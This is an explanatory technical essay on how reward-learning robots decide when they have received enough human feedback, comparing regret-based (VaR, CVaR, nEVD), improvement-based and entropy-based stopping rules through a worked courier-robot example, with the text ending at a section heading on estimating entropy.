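# Deciding when a learner has received enough human feedback

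## What it means to have enough feedback

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers what a person wants from what that person does. The person may show a robot how to do a task (a demonstration), pick the better of two attempts (a comparison), push the robot's arm onto a different course (a correction) or hit the emergency stop. All of this feedback takes the person's time, and the system eventually has to stop collecting it and act, which raises the question of when it has enough.

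The person giving the feedback is often badly placed to judge whether it is enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people find it difficult to inspect a robot's learned behaviour and tell whether it matches their intent. They propose that the robot itself judge whether it has received enough demonstrations, and they define "enough" formally. Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards from Multiple Types of Human Feedback*, extend that definition to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

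### A task with its reward missing

Researchers usually describe the robot's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state (where the robot stands, say) and the robot picks an action. The state and the action together fix the probabilities of the next state. A reward function attaches a number to each state, higher where the person is better pleased, and a policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. The value of a policy π under a reward function R is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ below 1:

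```
V(π, R) = expected sum of  R(s0) + γ·R(s1) + γ²·R(s2) + ...
```

If the reward function R is known, finding the best policy takes only computation, though sometimes a lot of it. In reward learning, the learner knows the states and actions, and in the simplest versions how actions change the state, but has to infer R. To keep this manageable, most work on sufficiency assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance to the goal or contact with an obstacle, so the learner only has to infer a short list of weights.

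Writing down a reward by hand can be hard. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver trades off many things at once and could not easily say how much each matters relative to the others. These tradeoffs also differ from one person to the next. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that clears plates from a table. How fast it should move and how far it should stay from obstacles depend on whose kitchen it is. Even when someone does write a reward by hand, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats it as one more piece of evidence about the reward that person intended.

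An invented case, small enough to compute by hand, makes the definitions concrete. A courier robot carries parcels from a garden gate to a front door. It can cross the lawn, follow the garden path or go round by the road. Each route is a complete policy, and its return is the total reward along the way. The learner considers four hypotheses about the householder's reward function:

| Hypothesis | Lawn | Path | Road | Average of the three |
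|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| h2 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| h3 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| h4 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

Under h1 and h2, the householder likes the path best and the lawn least, and under h2 they dislike the other two routes more strongly. h3 fits somebody in a hurry who does not mind the grass. h4 fits somebody who wants the path kept clear, perhaps because a toddler plays there. The last column shows the expected return of a robot that picks each route equally often.

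### From feedback to a belief about the reward

One stretch of behaviour usually fits several reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a four-state process in which an expert's policy keeps returning to the same few states. A high reward in any one of three of those states would explain the policy. They concluded that the learner should hold a probability distribution over reward functions, and they supplied the machinery for updating it. The learner starts from a prior, asks how probable the observed feedback would be under each candidate reward, and multiplies:

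```
P(R | feedback)  ∝  P(feedback | R) × P(R)
```

The result is the posterior. For realistic problems it cannot be computed exactly, so the learner draws samples from it. With only four hypotheses, the exact calculation is easy.

The factor P(feedback | R) needs a model of the human. The standard one is Boltzmann-rational: people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best. Jeon and colleagues showed that a wide range of feedback fits this mould once the learner specifies two things, namely the set of options from which the person chose and the robot behaviour (trajectory) to which each option corresponds. Then, with r(c) for the reward of the trajectory behind option c,

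```
P(person chooses c | R) = exp(β·r(c)) / sum over all options c' of exp(β·r(c'))
```

The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 the choices are random and the learner learns nothing from them. As β grows, mistakes become rare, and in the limit each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as every other. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the least committal distribution for a person whose choices are, on average, within some distance of the best option. The formula is still an assumption about people, and everything the learner later concludes about its own performance depends on it.

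For a comparison of two trajectories, the sum has only two terms, and the probability of each answer depends on the difference between the trajectories' rewards. Suppose the four courier hypotheses start out equally likely, β is 0.5, and the householder prefers the path to the road. That answer has probability 0.82 under h1, 0.95 under h2, 0.88 under h3 and 0.01 under h4. The updated probabilities of the hypotheses are roughly 0.31, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.004, so this one answer nearly rules out h4 but barely distinguishes among the other three.

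Demonstrations bring in more alternatives. At each step the demonstrator could have taken any available action, and the learner scores an action a in state s by Q(s, a), the reward that follows if one takes a and then acts as well as possible:

```
P(demonstration | R) = product over its steps (s, a) of
                       exp(β·Q(s, a)) / sum over actions b of exp(β·Q(s, b))
```

If the householder walks the path instead of answering a question about it, the courier's probabilities for the four rewards change from equal to about 0.37, 0.45, 0.17 and 0.004. The probability of h3 is half what it was after the comparison, because the householder also chose not to cross the lawn, and someone with reward h3 would have crossed it more often.

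Corrections and stops are implicit comparisons between two trajectories. A correction compares the trajectory the human produced with the one the robot was about to follow. A stop compares going this far and then standing still with carrying on. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several feedback types at once, models stopping differently. In its simulations, the chance that the human intervenes at a given moment depends on the regret the robot has accumulated so far.

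A fixed quota ("collect twenty") is a poor definition of enough, partly because pieces of feedback differ a good deal in what they teach. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a learner five pieces of feedback of one type at a time and measured how large a region of reward weights remained possible. Demonstrations left the smallest region, since each one carries many implicit comparisons, and stops left the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region. Feedback of the same type also varies in quality. Trinh and colleagues' robot requested more demonstrations before it stopped asking when the demonstrations were correct but redundant or unhelpful than when they were informative.

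A learner cannot fully identify the reward function from feedback, so enough feedback has to mean something less than that. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the best policy unchanged, so behaviour cannot reveal the scale. Larian, Lin and colleagues characterise a more troublesome ambiguity. Even unlimited feedback in a single environment is consistent with several reward functions, and the best behaviour under each may differ once the environment changes. The courier example has a small version of this problem. h1 and h2 rank the three routes identically (path, road, lawn), so a householder who never makes mistakes would give the same answers under both. Only mistakes could distinguish them. At β = 0.5, a householder with reward h1 picks the road over the path 18% of the time, compared with only 5% for one with h2.

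This does not affect the courier's choice of route, because the same path is best under both possible rewards. That suggests judging whether feedback is sufficient by the quality of the policy, even if the reward remains partly unknown.

### The formal definition

The quality of a policy here means its regret: the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the learner's policy, with the human's true reward as the judge. The literature also calls this the expected value difference, or EVD. Since the scale of a reward function is arbitrary, a regret of "3" could be trivial or disastrous. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide it by the regret of a policy that acts at random:

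```
nEVD = (V_best − V_learner) / (V_best − V_random)
```

The normalised expected value difference (nEVD) is 0 for an optimal policy, 1 for one as bad as random, and above 1 for one that is worse. Suppose the courier takes the path. Under h1 and h2, its nEVD is 0. Under h3, the path earns 9 and the lawn would earn 10, so the regret is 1. A random choice earns 8, with a regret of 2, so the nEVD is 1/2 = 0.5. Under h4, the path earns 0, the road would earn 9 and a random choice 5. The path's regret is therefore 9 and the random choice's is 4, which gives an nEVD of 9/4 = 2.25.

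The user of the system sets a threshold ε, the largest regret that he or she will accept, and a confidence level α. Feedback D is then sufficient for policy π when

```
P( regret(π, R_true) ≤ ε  |  D )  ≥  α
```

Given everything the human has shown so far, the learner must assign a probability of at least α to its regret being no larger than ε. In their main experiments, Trinh and colleagues set α at 0.95 and tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.5, because they considered a policy more than half as bad as random unreasonable. Brown and Niekum (2017) had earlier posed a closely related problem in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They sought a high-confidence upper bound on the regret of any given policy, including a hand-tuned one, when the true reward is known only through demonstrations.

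The definition leaves open which policy the learner will follow. Trinh and colleagues use the MAP policy, which is optimal for the single most probable reward function. However, Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for the *average* reward under the posterior has the smallest expected regret, and they warned that the most probable reward can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks. So a learner may fail the test because it needs more feedback or because it is using the feedback it has poorly.

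Trinh and colleagues offer a second definition for cases where a safe but mediocre policy already exists. The learner has enough feedback when it is confident that its policy improves on the existing one by a chosen percentage. This suits someone upgrading a robot that already works, but it doesn't guarantee that the new policy is close to the best one.

The probability in the definition describes the learner's belief. If the true reward is none of h1 to h4, or if the householder errs in ways that the Boltzmann model does not allow for, the courier can satisfy the inequality by a wide margin and still take a route that the householder hates.

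### Two errors and what they cost

A learner that applies such a rule can make two kinds of error. A premature stop, or false positive, occurs when the learner declares the feedback sufficient although its true regret is above ε. A needless request, or false negative, occurs when it asks for more feedback although its true regret is already low enough.

A needless request takes a person's time and attention. Bıyık and colleagues assign every question a penalty, which can reflect how long it takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already been asked. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 publications on robots that learn from the people they work with, and describes giving feedback as a secondary task for factory workers, beside their main one. Five of the publications measured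 cognitive load. Requested feedback may also be less useful. In the paper's virtual-reality experiment on how a robot should move around people, feedback that participants gave on their own initiative captured perceived safety better than feedback that the system prompted. This is one experiment in one setting, but it is a reason to doubt that extra requests add evidence without any drawback.

The harm from a premature stop depends on what the robot does next. Coroiu and colleagues note that collisions in a shared workspace can injure people, especially where industrial robots generate high forces. A premature stop is also harder to notice than a pointless question, which the person answering can recognize, because the learner no longer collects the feedback that could have exposed the mistake. The burden of a pointless question ends once it is answered, whereas the regret from a premature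 stop recurs every time the robot acts.

The choice of confidence level α implies a judgement about how much worse it is to stop too early than to make a needless request. Suppose it is 19 times as bad, and the learner assigns probability p to its regret being acceptable. If a needless request counts as a loss of 1, stopping now has an expected loss of 19 × (1 − p), and asking again has an expected loss of p. These are equal at p = 0.95, so the customary α of 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of 19 to 1, and 0.99 to a ratio of 99 to 1. This calculation is crude, because it ignores what the next answer would teach and treats a regret just above ε as if it were a catastrophe, but it does suggest that a surgical robot should have a higher default α than a lawnmower.

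### Two questions that look similar

Deciding when to stop training a neural network is different from deciding when to stop collecting feedback. In training, the dataset is already collected, and engineers decide how many more passes of optimisation will help before the network starts to fit noise. Even if they stop at the ideal point, the dataset may contain far too few comparisons to determine what people want.

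Another related problem is deciding whether to ask for help in one particular situation. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, studied robots that plan with a language model. If such a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a plastic and a metal bowl on the counter, it should ask which one. Their method, KnowNo, has the language model propose and score next steps, keeps every step whose score passes a threshold calibrated on example scenarios, and calls a human if more than one step is left. It achieved the level of task success that the user had specified with 10 to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with. This guarantee applies to completing tasks like those in the calibration set, and the robot has to decide whether to ask each time it gets an instruction. Sufficiency is about when to end a period of teaching, after which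 the learner acts on a policy across all the states it may meet. A robot may have to make both decisions. For example, a courier robot that has rightly stopped asking about routes may still have to ask which of two parcels to take.

### Which belief is enough?

Return to the courier at the gate, and suppose that its feedback has left it with one of two beliefs:

| Hypothesis | nEVD of the path | Belief A | Belief B |
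|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| h3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| h4 | 2.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The learner has nearly identified the reward function with belief B, but with belief A it cannot choose between h1 and h2 and has not fully excluded the other two hypotheses. Under both beliefs, the path is the best route for the most probable hypothesis (h1 and h2 tie in A, and the path is best under both) and for the average reward. In which case should the householder be content to let the courier go?

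Researchers have proposed three families of rules to settle such cases. Under a regret rule, which Trinh and colleagues advocate, the learner uses the posterior to compute a high-confidence upper bound on its regret (a value-at-risk) and stops when the bound falls to ε or below.

Under an information rule, the learner decides when to stop based on its uncertainty about the reward itself. Larian, Belsare and colleagues tested a version that stops when the entropy of the posterior, a measure of how spread out the belief is, has fallen far enough. Another version stops when the best remaining question would yield too little information to justify asking it. Bıyık and colleagues derived this condition for comparisons, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, tested it with simulated users in four environments.

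Under a stability rule, the learner stops when its policy has stayed the same through a set number of consecutive pieces of feedback, called the patience. This rule takes the least computation of the three because it needs neither a bound nor an entropy. It checks only the policy, so it would detect no change if a courier kept choosing the path while its belief moved from A to B.

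## Stopping when regret is probably small

Trinh and colleagues use the value-at-risk (VaR), a quantity from finance, to test whether feedback meets the definition of sufficiency. The VaR at level α is the smallest number z for which the posterior probability that regret is at most z reaches α. Feedback meets the definition exactly when the VaR is no larger than ε, so the learner computes the VaR and compares it with ε.

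With four hypotheses, the courier can compute this exactly. It lists the path's nEVD under each hypothesis from smallest to largest and adds up the probabilities until the total reaches 0.95. Under belief A, h1 and h2 both give the path an nEVD of 0 and together have probability 0.96, so the VaR is 0 and the courier stops whatever ε is. Under belief B, h1 has probability 0.94, and the total passes 0.95 only when h4 is added, with an nEVD of 2.25. The VaR is then 2.25, so the courier has to keep asking. The courier can stop under A despite being unsure between h1 and h2 because the difference between them doesn't affect the route, but it can't stop under B even though it is nearly certain of a single reward.

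### The procedure

A realistic learner works with samples from the posterior, which it draws by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that moves through the space of reward functions in small random steps and spends more time where the posterior is high. After each new demonstration the learner does the following:

1. Update the posterior, run the Markov chain and keep n sampled reward functions.
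2. Take the most probable reward function and compute the best policy for it. This is the policy under test.
3. Under each sampled reward, compute the value of the best possible policy, of the learner's policy and of a random policy, and from these the learner's nEVD.
4. Sort the n results from smallest to largest.
5. Read off the result at a place slightly above αn, far enough up the list that with 95% confidence it is no smaller than the true VaR.
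6. Stop if that result is at most ε. Otherwise request another demonstration and start again.

In step 3, the learner treats each sampled reward in turn as if it were the true one. Most of the computation goes into finding the best policy for each sample. The other two values take little computation when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the learner can work out once how often each feature occurs under a policy and then multiply the result by each sample's weights. Trinh and colleagues still list the repeated MCMC runs as a limitation because the runs take a lot of time and computing power.

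The procedure uses two different confidence levels. The level α is the share of the posterior probability for which regret must be small, and the user sets it according to how much risk they will tolerate. The 95% in step 5 covers only the error from using a finite number of samples. More computing reduces this error, but only more feedback or a better policy can lower the VaR itself. The 95% also applies to a single check, so a learner that checks after every demonstration risks an error each time.

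### Where the bound came from

Most of this method comes from *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, conference version 2018). Their introduction describes a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. They suggest that if the bound on its loss is too high, the robot could request more demonstrations until the loss is, with high confidence, within an allowed margin. This is the stopping rule in outline, but in their experiments they used the bound for other purposes, such as ranking policies.

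They compared the VaR bound with a worst-case bound that needs no posterior. If the absolute values of the reward weights add up to 1, the learner does worst when all the weight is on the feature where its behaviour differs most from the demonstrator's. The largest such difference therefore bounds the loss, provided that the demonstrator behaves optimally and the demonstrations accurately show how often the demonstrator encounters each feature. In a driving simulation with a single demonstration of safe driving, this bound was 5.51 for a policy that never hit another car but kept to the right-hand lane, and 4.11 for a policy that tried to hit cars. It ranked the policies wrongly because the demonstrator had changed lanes at random, and the difference in lane use outweighed the difference in collisions, which were less frequent. The VaR bound ranked them correctly, at 0.85 for the safe policy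 and 2.44 for the aggressive one, because it gives weight only to rewards under which the demonstration would have been likely.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) then used these bounds to decide what the robot should ask about. Trinh and colleagues adopted that idea as an option, letting the robot request a demonstration from the state where the VaR of its loss is highest. They added the normalised regret and the decision to stop.

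### Why raw regret has no usable threshold

The 0.85 and 2.44 from the driving simulation rank two policies, but it is hard to say whether 0.85 is good enough to let the car drive, partly because the scale of rewards is arbitrary. Multiplying a householder's rewards by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the householder's choices exactly the same, but makes the regret of any policy ten times as large.

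Brown and Niekum make the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, and Trinh and colleagues similarly fix the length of the weight vector, so that samples don't differ in scale for no reason. The resulting regret value still isn't meaningful to a user, because it depends on how the designers defined the features, how long the task lasts and how heavily the learner discounts later rewards. A regret limit of 0.5 might be very strict for one task and have no effect in another.

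Thresholds in raw units can work when those units already mean something. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a related rule to a simulated walking task, requiring returns from 1,000 to 2,000 with 80% confidence, and finds that higher required returns take more expert trajectories. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner usually knows the reward and has to infer only the constraints that the expert respects.

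The nEVD avoids this problem. If every return under h3 were ten times as large, the regrets of the path and of a random route would both grow tenfold, and the path's nEVD would still be 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 means the learner loses at most 30% of what random behaviour would lose.

This comparison can mislead when a random policy is nearly as good as the best one. Suppose a fifth householder hardly cares which way the courier goes and values the lawn, path and road at 10, 9.9 and 9.8. A random choice earns 9.9 on average, so its regret is 0.1. A courier that takes the road has a regret of 0.2 and therefore an nEVD of 2, which fails every threshold that Trinh and colleagues tried, even though the difference is negligible. If all three routes were worth the same, the nEVD would be 0 divided by 0. A program has to catch such samples before sorting, for example by counting the regret as zero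 whenever the values of the best and random policies differ by less than some tolerance.

The learner therefore tends to make needless requests when random behaviour is near-optimal. When random behaviour is disastrous, the learner can stop too early, which is more worrying. Suppose the routes are worth 10, 0 and −1,000, perhaps because the last one crosses a pond. A random choice averages −330, so its regret is 340. A courier that takes the route worth 0 has a regret of 10 and an nEVD of 0.03. It passes even at ε = 0.1, although all it has done is avoid the pond. Random behaviour is usually disastrous in long tasks where one wrong action can ruin the outcome, so a user should look at some policies with an nEVD near ε before trusting the threshold.

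### Bounding the quantile with a finite sample

With n sampled rewards, a simple estimate of the 95% quantile is the value at position 0.95n in the sorted list, which is position 950 for 1,000 samples. This estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high, and if it is too low, the learner may stop too early. To make that less likely, the learner can use a value further up the list, with the binomial distribution determining how much further.

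Let q be the true VaR and let Z1 ≤ Z2 ≤ ... ≤ Zn be the sorted results. Suppose for now that the samples are independent and that regret has a continuous distribution. Each sample then falls below q with probability α, like a coin that lands heads with probability α, and the number of samples below q follows a binomial distribution. The result at place j is at least q exactly when no more than j − 1 samples are below q. Hence

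```
P(Zj ≥ q) = P(at most j − 1 of n samples fall below q)
          = sum for i = 0 to j − 1 of  C(n, i) · α^i · (1 − α)^(n − i)
```

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. The learner takes the smallest j for which this sum reaches 0.95.

A good policy is often exactly optimal for many of the sampled rewards, so its regret is not continuously distributed and the list starts with a long run of zeros. The chance that a sample lies strictly below q is then at most α, rather than exactly α. This can only raise the chance that Zj is at least q, so the bound still holds.

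The formula also gives the smallest usable sample. The highest bound the learner can use is its largest result, Zn, which is below q only if all n samples are. This happens with probability α^n. For a 95% quantile and 95% confidence, 0.95^n must be at most 0.05. It is 0.051 at n = 58 and 0.048 at n = 59, so the learner needs at least 59 independent samples, and with exactly 59 it must use the largest as its bound. At the same confidence, a 90% quantile needs 29 samples and a 99% quantile needs 299.

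With 1,000 samples, the number below q has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 6.9. Place 950 gives a confidence of only about 46%. The confidence first exceeds 95% at place 962, so the learner discards the 38 worst results and uses the next worst.

This margin can mean that the person has to answer extra questions. Under belief A the courier's exact VaR is 0, but a courier relying on 1,000 samples would need at least 962 zeros and would get 960 on average. In more than half of runs its bound would be 0.5 or higher, and with a stricter ε it would ask again. With 10,000 samples it would need roughly 9,540 zeros and would get 9,600 on average, so it would nearly always stop. When the bound is only slightly too high, it makes sense to draw more samples before asking another question, since sampling requires nothing from the householder.

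### An index that is one too low

Trinh and colleagues' formula for the place does not quite follow from their derivation. Their equation 8 is the sum above, which runs to j − 1. They then set the place equal to the inverse binomial value, the smallest k for which the sum up to k reaches 0.95. But equation 8 requires j − 1 to equal that value, so the correct place is one higher. The version in the conference proceedings has the same equation and index.

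| Independent samples | Place by equation 8 | Its confidence | Place as stated | Its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59 | 95% | 58 | 80% |
| 100 | 99 | 96% | 98 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 962 | 96% | 961 | 94% |

The slip hardly matters with 1,000 samples, but it does with 59. It probably goes back to Brown and Niekum, whose version of the sum runs to j instead of j − 1. They then replace the binomial distribution with a normal approximation, and the pseudocode of Trinh and colleagues uses the formula that results:

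```
j = nα + 1.645·√(nα(1 − α)) − 1/2,  rounded up
```

For 1,000 samples this also gives 961. With + 1/2 in place of − 1/2 it gives 962. The approximation can also overstate confidence in small samples. For n = 30 the published formula gives place 30, which exists, so a program would return a bound without any warning, even though the true confidence is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. Anyone who implements the rule should compute the exact binomial sum, which standard statistics libraries provide, and prevent the program from stopping when even the largest result gives less than 95% confidence.

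### Samples from a Markov chain count for fewer

The derivation assumed independent samples, but MCMC does not produce them. Each reward function in the chain is a small step away from the one before. If the learner's policy does well under one sample, it will probably do well under the next, so a hundred low-regret samples in a row may all come from one region of the posterior.

Doss, Flegal and colleagues (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, worked out how correlation between samples affects the error of a quantile estimate. Let I be 1 when a sample falls below the α-quantile and 0 otherwise. With independent samples, the variance of the estimate is proportional to the variance of I, which is α(1 − α). For a Markov chain, we add to α(1 − α) twice the sum of the covariances between I at one step and I at every later step. When neighbouring samples resemble each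 other, these covariances are positive, and the true error is larger than the formula for independent samples implies.

One can express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give the same precision:

```
n_eff = n / (1 + 2·(ρ1 + ρ2 + ρ3 + ...))
```

Here ρt is the correlation between values t steps apart. Suppose the correlations of I fall off as 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. They add up to 9, so the denominator is 19 and 1,000 samples are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. By the calculation above, that is too few for 95% confidence in a 95% quantile, even with the largest result as the bound. A learner that treated the samples as independent would use the result at place 962, which would not be a valid bound.

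Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, found that chains often estimate tail quantiles less efficiently than the mean or median. They note that this matters particularly when a decision depends on whether a quantile is above or below a fixed value. The nEVD rule makes this kind of decision. They recommend computing the effective sample size for the specific quantile, running at least four chains from different starting points, and having a total effective sample size above 400.

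Their method for the error of a quantile uses the effective number of samples instead of the actual number. For a one-sided 95% bound, the learner takes the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters n_eff·α + 1 and n_eff·(1 − α) + 1, then uses the result at that fraction of the sorted list. If 4,000 samples are worth 400 independent ones, that is about the 96.5th percentile, or place 3,860. If all 4,000 were independent, the binomial rule would give a place near 3,824.

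Brown and Niekum took a simpler precaution in their grid-world experiments. They ran the chain for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th sample after that, which left 495. Spacing the samples out weakens the correlation between them, but whether it weakens it enough depends on the chain, so the effective sample size still needs checking.

None of these corrections helps if the chain misses part of the posterior. For example, a courier might have a continuum of possible rewards in which people who like the path and people who want it kept clear for a toddler form two separate clusters. A chain that starts in the first cluster and never crosses to the second will return only zeros. Its effective sample size may look excellent, and the courier will stop. Trinh and colleagues cite Ramachandran and Amir's result that the chain in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning approaches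 the posterior quickly. Vehtari and colleagues are warier about MCMC in general and write that strong guarantees for a finite run are rare. Running several chains is a practical safeguard. If they get stuck in different clusters, the effective sample size that Vehtari and colleagues compute from all the chains drops to about the number of clusters found.

### Improvement over a policy that already works

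In their second definition of sufficiency, for robots that already have a safe but mediocre policy, Trinh and colleagues replace regret with the percent improvement over a baseline (PIOB):

```
PIOB = (V_learner − V_baseline) / V_baseline
```

The learner computes this under every sampled reward, as before. A high value is now good, so the learner needs a lower bound. It therefore uses the 5% quantile instead of the 95% quantile and counts places from the bottom of the list. It stops when the lower bound exceeds the improvement the user asked for. It again needs at least 59 independent samples.

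Suppose the courier currently takes the road and considers switching to the path. The return would improve by 43% under h1 (from 7 to 10), 150% under h2 and 80% under h3. Under h4 it would fall from 9 to 0, a change of −100%. Belief A gives h4 a probability of 2%, so the 5% quantile of the improvement is the next value up, 43%, and an owner who wanted an improvement of at least 40% could let the courier switch. Belief B gives h4 a probability of 6%, so the 5% quantile is −100% and the courier has to keep asking.

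Dividing by V_baseline works for the courier, whose returns are positive, but if the baseline is worth 0, the improvement is undefined, and if it is worth less than 0, the sign flips. For example, if every step carries a penalty and the baseline policy is worth −10, a new policy worth −5 halves the total penalty, yet its PIOB is (−5 + 10)/(−10), or −50%. A policy worth −20 doubles the penalty and has a PIOB of +100%. A learner using this formula could therefore conclude that it had enough feedback because its policy had become worse. Negative values are common, since designers often add a small penalty to each step so that the robot finishes quickly.

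Dividing by the absolute value of V_baseline corrects the sign but doesn't help when V_baseline is near 0. The measure also still depends on any arbitrary constant added to every return. Adding 100 to every return in the courier example would not affect the choice of route, but it would shrink the improvement under h1 from 43% to 3%. The nEVD would not change, because the constant cancels in both the numerator and the denominator.

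A safer denominator is V_best − V_baseline, the largest possible gain from switching away from the baseline. The ratio is then the share of that gain the learner has achieved, and it equals 1 minus an nEVD that uses the baseline policy instead of the random one. It is undefined only when the baseline is already optimal, in which case no learned policy can improve on it. Another option is to bound the difference in value without dividing, but the threshold must then be set in raw reward units.

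### What the quantile leaves out

Suppose that belief B shifts two percentage points from h4 to h1, giving h1 a probability of 0.96 and h4 a probability of 0.04. The probability of zero regret now exceeds 0.95, so the VaR drops from 2.25 to 0 and the courier stops collecting feedback. Its chance of walking into the toddler's play area has fallen by only a third, from 6% to 4%.

Any rule with a cut-off has cases that fall just on either side of it. More seriously, the VaR does not depend on what happens beyond the quantile. If h4 gave the path an nEVD of 225 instead of 2.25, the VaR of the altered belief would still be 0. Belief A and the altered belief B also get the same verdict, although half of the remaining 4% in belief A belongs to h3, under which the path is only moderately bad. This follows from the definition of sufficiency, which limits how often regret may exceed ε but not by how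 much.

The usual reply is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average regret in the worst 1 − α share of cases. For the courier at α = 0.95, this is the worst 5% of the probability:

```
Belief A:          (0.02 × 2.25 + 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 1.1
Altered belief B:  (0.04 × 2.25 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05              = 1.8
Belief B:          (0.05 × 2.25) / 0.05                         = 2.25
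```

The CVaR differs between the two beliefs that had the same VaR, and it falls gradually as the probability of h4 falls. It is never smaller than the VaR at the same α, so a rule based on it is stricter. With ε at 0.5, the courier would have to continue under all three beliefs.

The amount of extra feedback needed depends on what is still uncertain. With β at 0.5 as before, one more answer in favor of the path rather than the road would cut the probability of h4 in the altered belief B from 0.04 to about 0.0006 and the CVaR to about 0.03. Under belief A, the same answer would lower the CVaR to 0.21, most of which comes from h3. A further answer in favor of the path rather than the lawn would lower it to 0.08. One or two more questions seem worth asking to protect a toddler. A task with many unlikely but bad hypotheses would require more.

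The CVaR is harder to estimate than the VaR. With 1,000 samples it is the average of the 50 worst results, and a handful of them can dominate it. A hypothesis with probability 1 in 2,000 will be missing from 1,000 independent samples 61% of the time, however bad it is. The binomial argument does not carry over either, because counting samples below a quantile gives no information about how large the rest might be. Normalisation can also make the nEVD enormous for no good reason when random behaviour is almost optimal, and a few such samples may inflate the CVaR without changing the VaR. A user who prefers the CVaR should therefore set a minimum value for the denominator. A simpler alternative is to keep the VaR and raise α. At α = 0.99 the VaR is 2.25 for both belief A and the altered belief B, so the courier would continue in each case, though it would now need at least 299 independent samples.

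Brown and Niekum named CVaR as a possible replacement, since their method works with any risk measure computable from samples. Later work has mostly used CVaR to choose the policy. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) finds policies that balance expected return against CVaR, with a setting for the user's risk aversion. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that the same approach also works with entropic risk, a smoother measure that is differentiable everywhere and so suits gradient-based optimisation.

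This matters for stopping because a learner can sometimes lower its risk without new feedback. Under the original belief B, the road has an nEVD of 1 if h1 is true and 0 if h4 is true. Its VaR and CVaR are both 1, compared with 2.25 for the path, so a courier that wanted only to limit its worst cases would take the road. On average it would do much worse, with an expected nEVD of 0.94 instead of 0.135. None of the three routes lowers the VaR to 0.5, so under that belief the courier still has to ask for more feedback.

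## Stopping when little is left to learn about the reward

The simplest information rule sets a limit on the entropy of the posterior:

```
H = sum over all hypotheses of  p · log2(1/p)
```

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the courier's four equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 2 bits. Belief A, which gives h1 and h2 a probability of 0.48 each, has 1.24 bits. Belief B, which gives h1 a probability of 0.94 and h4 a probability of 0.06, has 0.33 bits. A courier that stops once the entropy of its belief is below 0.4 bits would therefore stop under belief B and keep asking under belief A. When it used the VaR at a level of 0.95, it stopped under belief A and kept asking under belief B.

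### Entropy on a scale from 0 to 1

A limit in bits is hard to set for a realistic task. If the reward weights can vary continuously, the entropy has no lower limit. It keeps falling as the posterior narrows and eventually becomes negative. Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, therefore convert it into a confidence score:

```
F = (H_max − H) / (H_max − H_min)
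```

The learner stops when F exceeds a threshold τ between 0 and 1. For the courier, H_max is 2 bits and H_min is 0, so F is 0.38 under belief A and 0.84 under belief B. With a threshold of 0.8, the learner would therefore stop under belief B but not under belief A. The paper also calls F "normalised entropy", although F rises as the entropy falls, so anyone who reimplements the rule should check the direction of the scale.

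To set H_max and H_min for continuous weights, Larian and colleagues ran three calibration experiments for each of their four types of feedback, recorded the entropy after every piece of feedback, and took the highest and lowest values from all twelve runs. An F of 1 thus means that the learner is as certain as it ever was during calibration, which depends on how long calibration lasted. Quadrupling the amount of feedback typically halves the posterior's width in each direction, which lowers the entropy by about one bit per free weight. Longer calibration runs would therefore lower H_min, and the same τ would then require more feedback.

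Because the twelve runs share one scale, the other types of feedback are measured against the most informative one. In a gridworld, a small simulated world of square cells, demonstrations raised F fastest, followed by comparisons and corrections, while stops hardly changed it. The plot of these averages over 20 runs ends at 0.25. Larian and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.6, so more than half of them were higher than the average F ever reached, though F may have risen further in individual runs.

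### Estimating the entropy from samples

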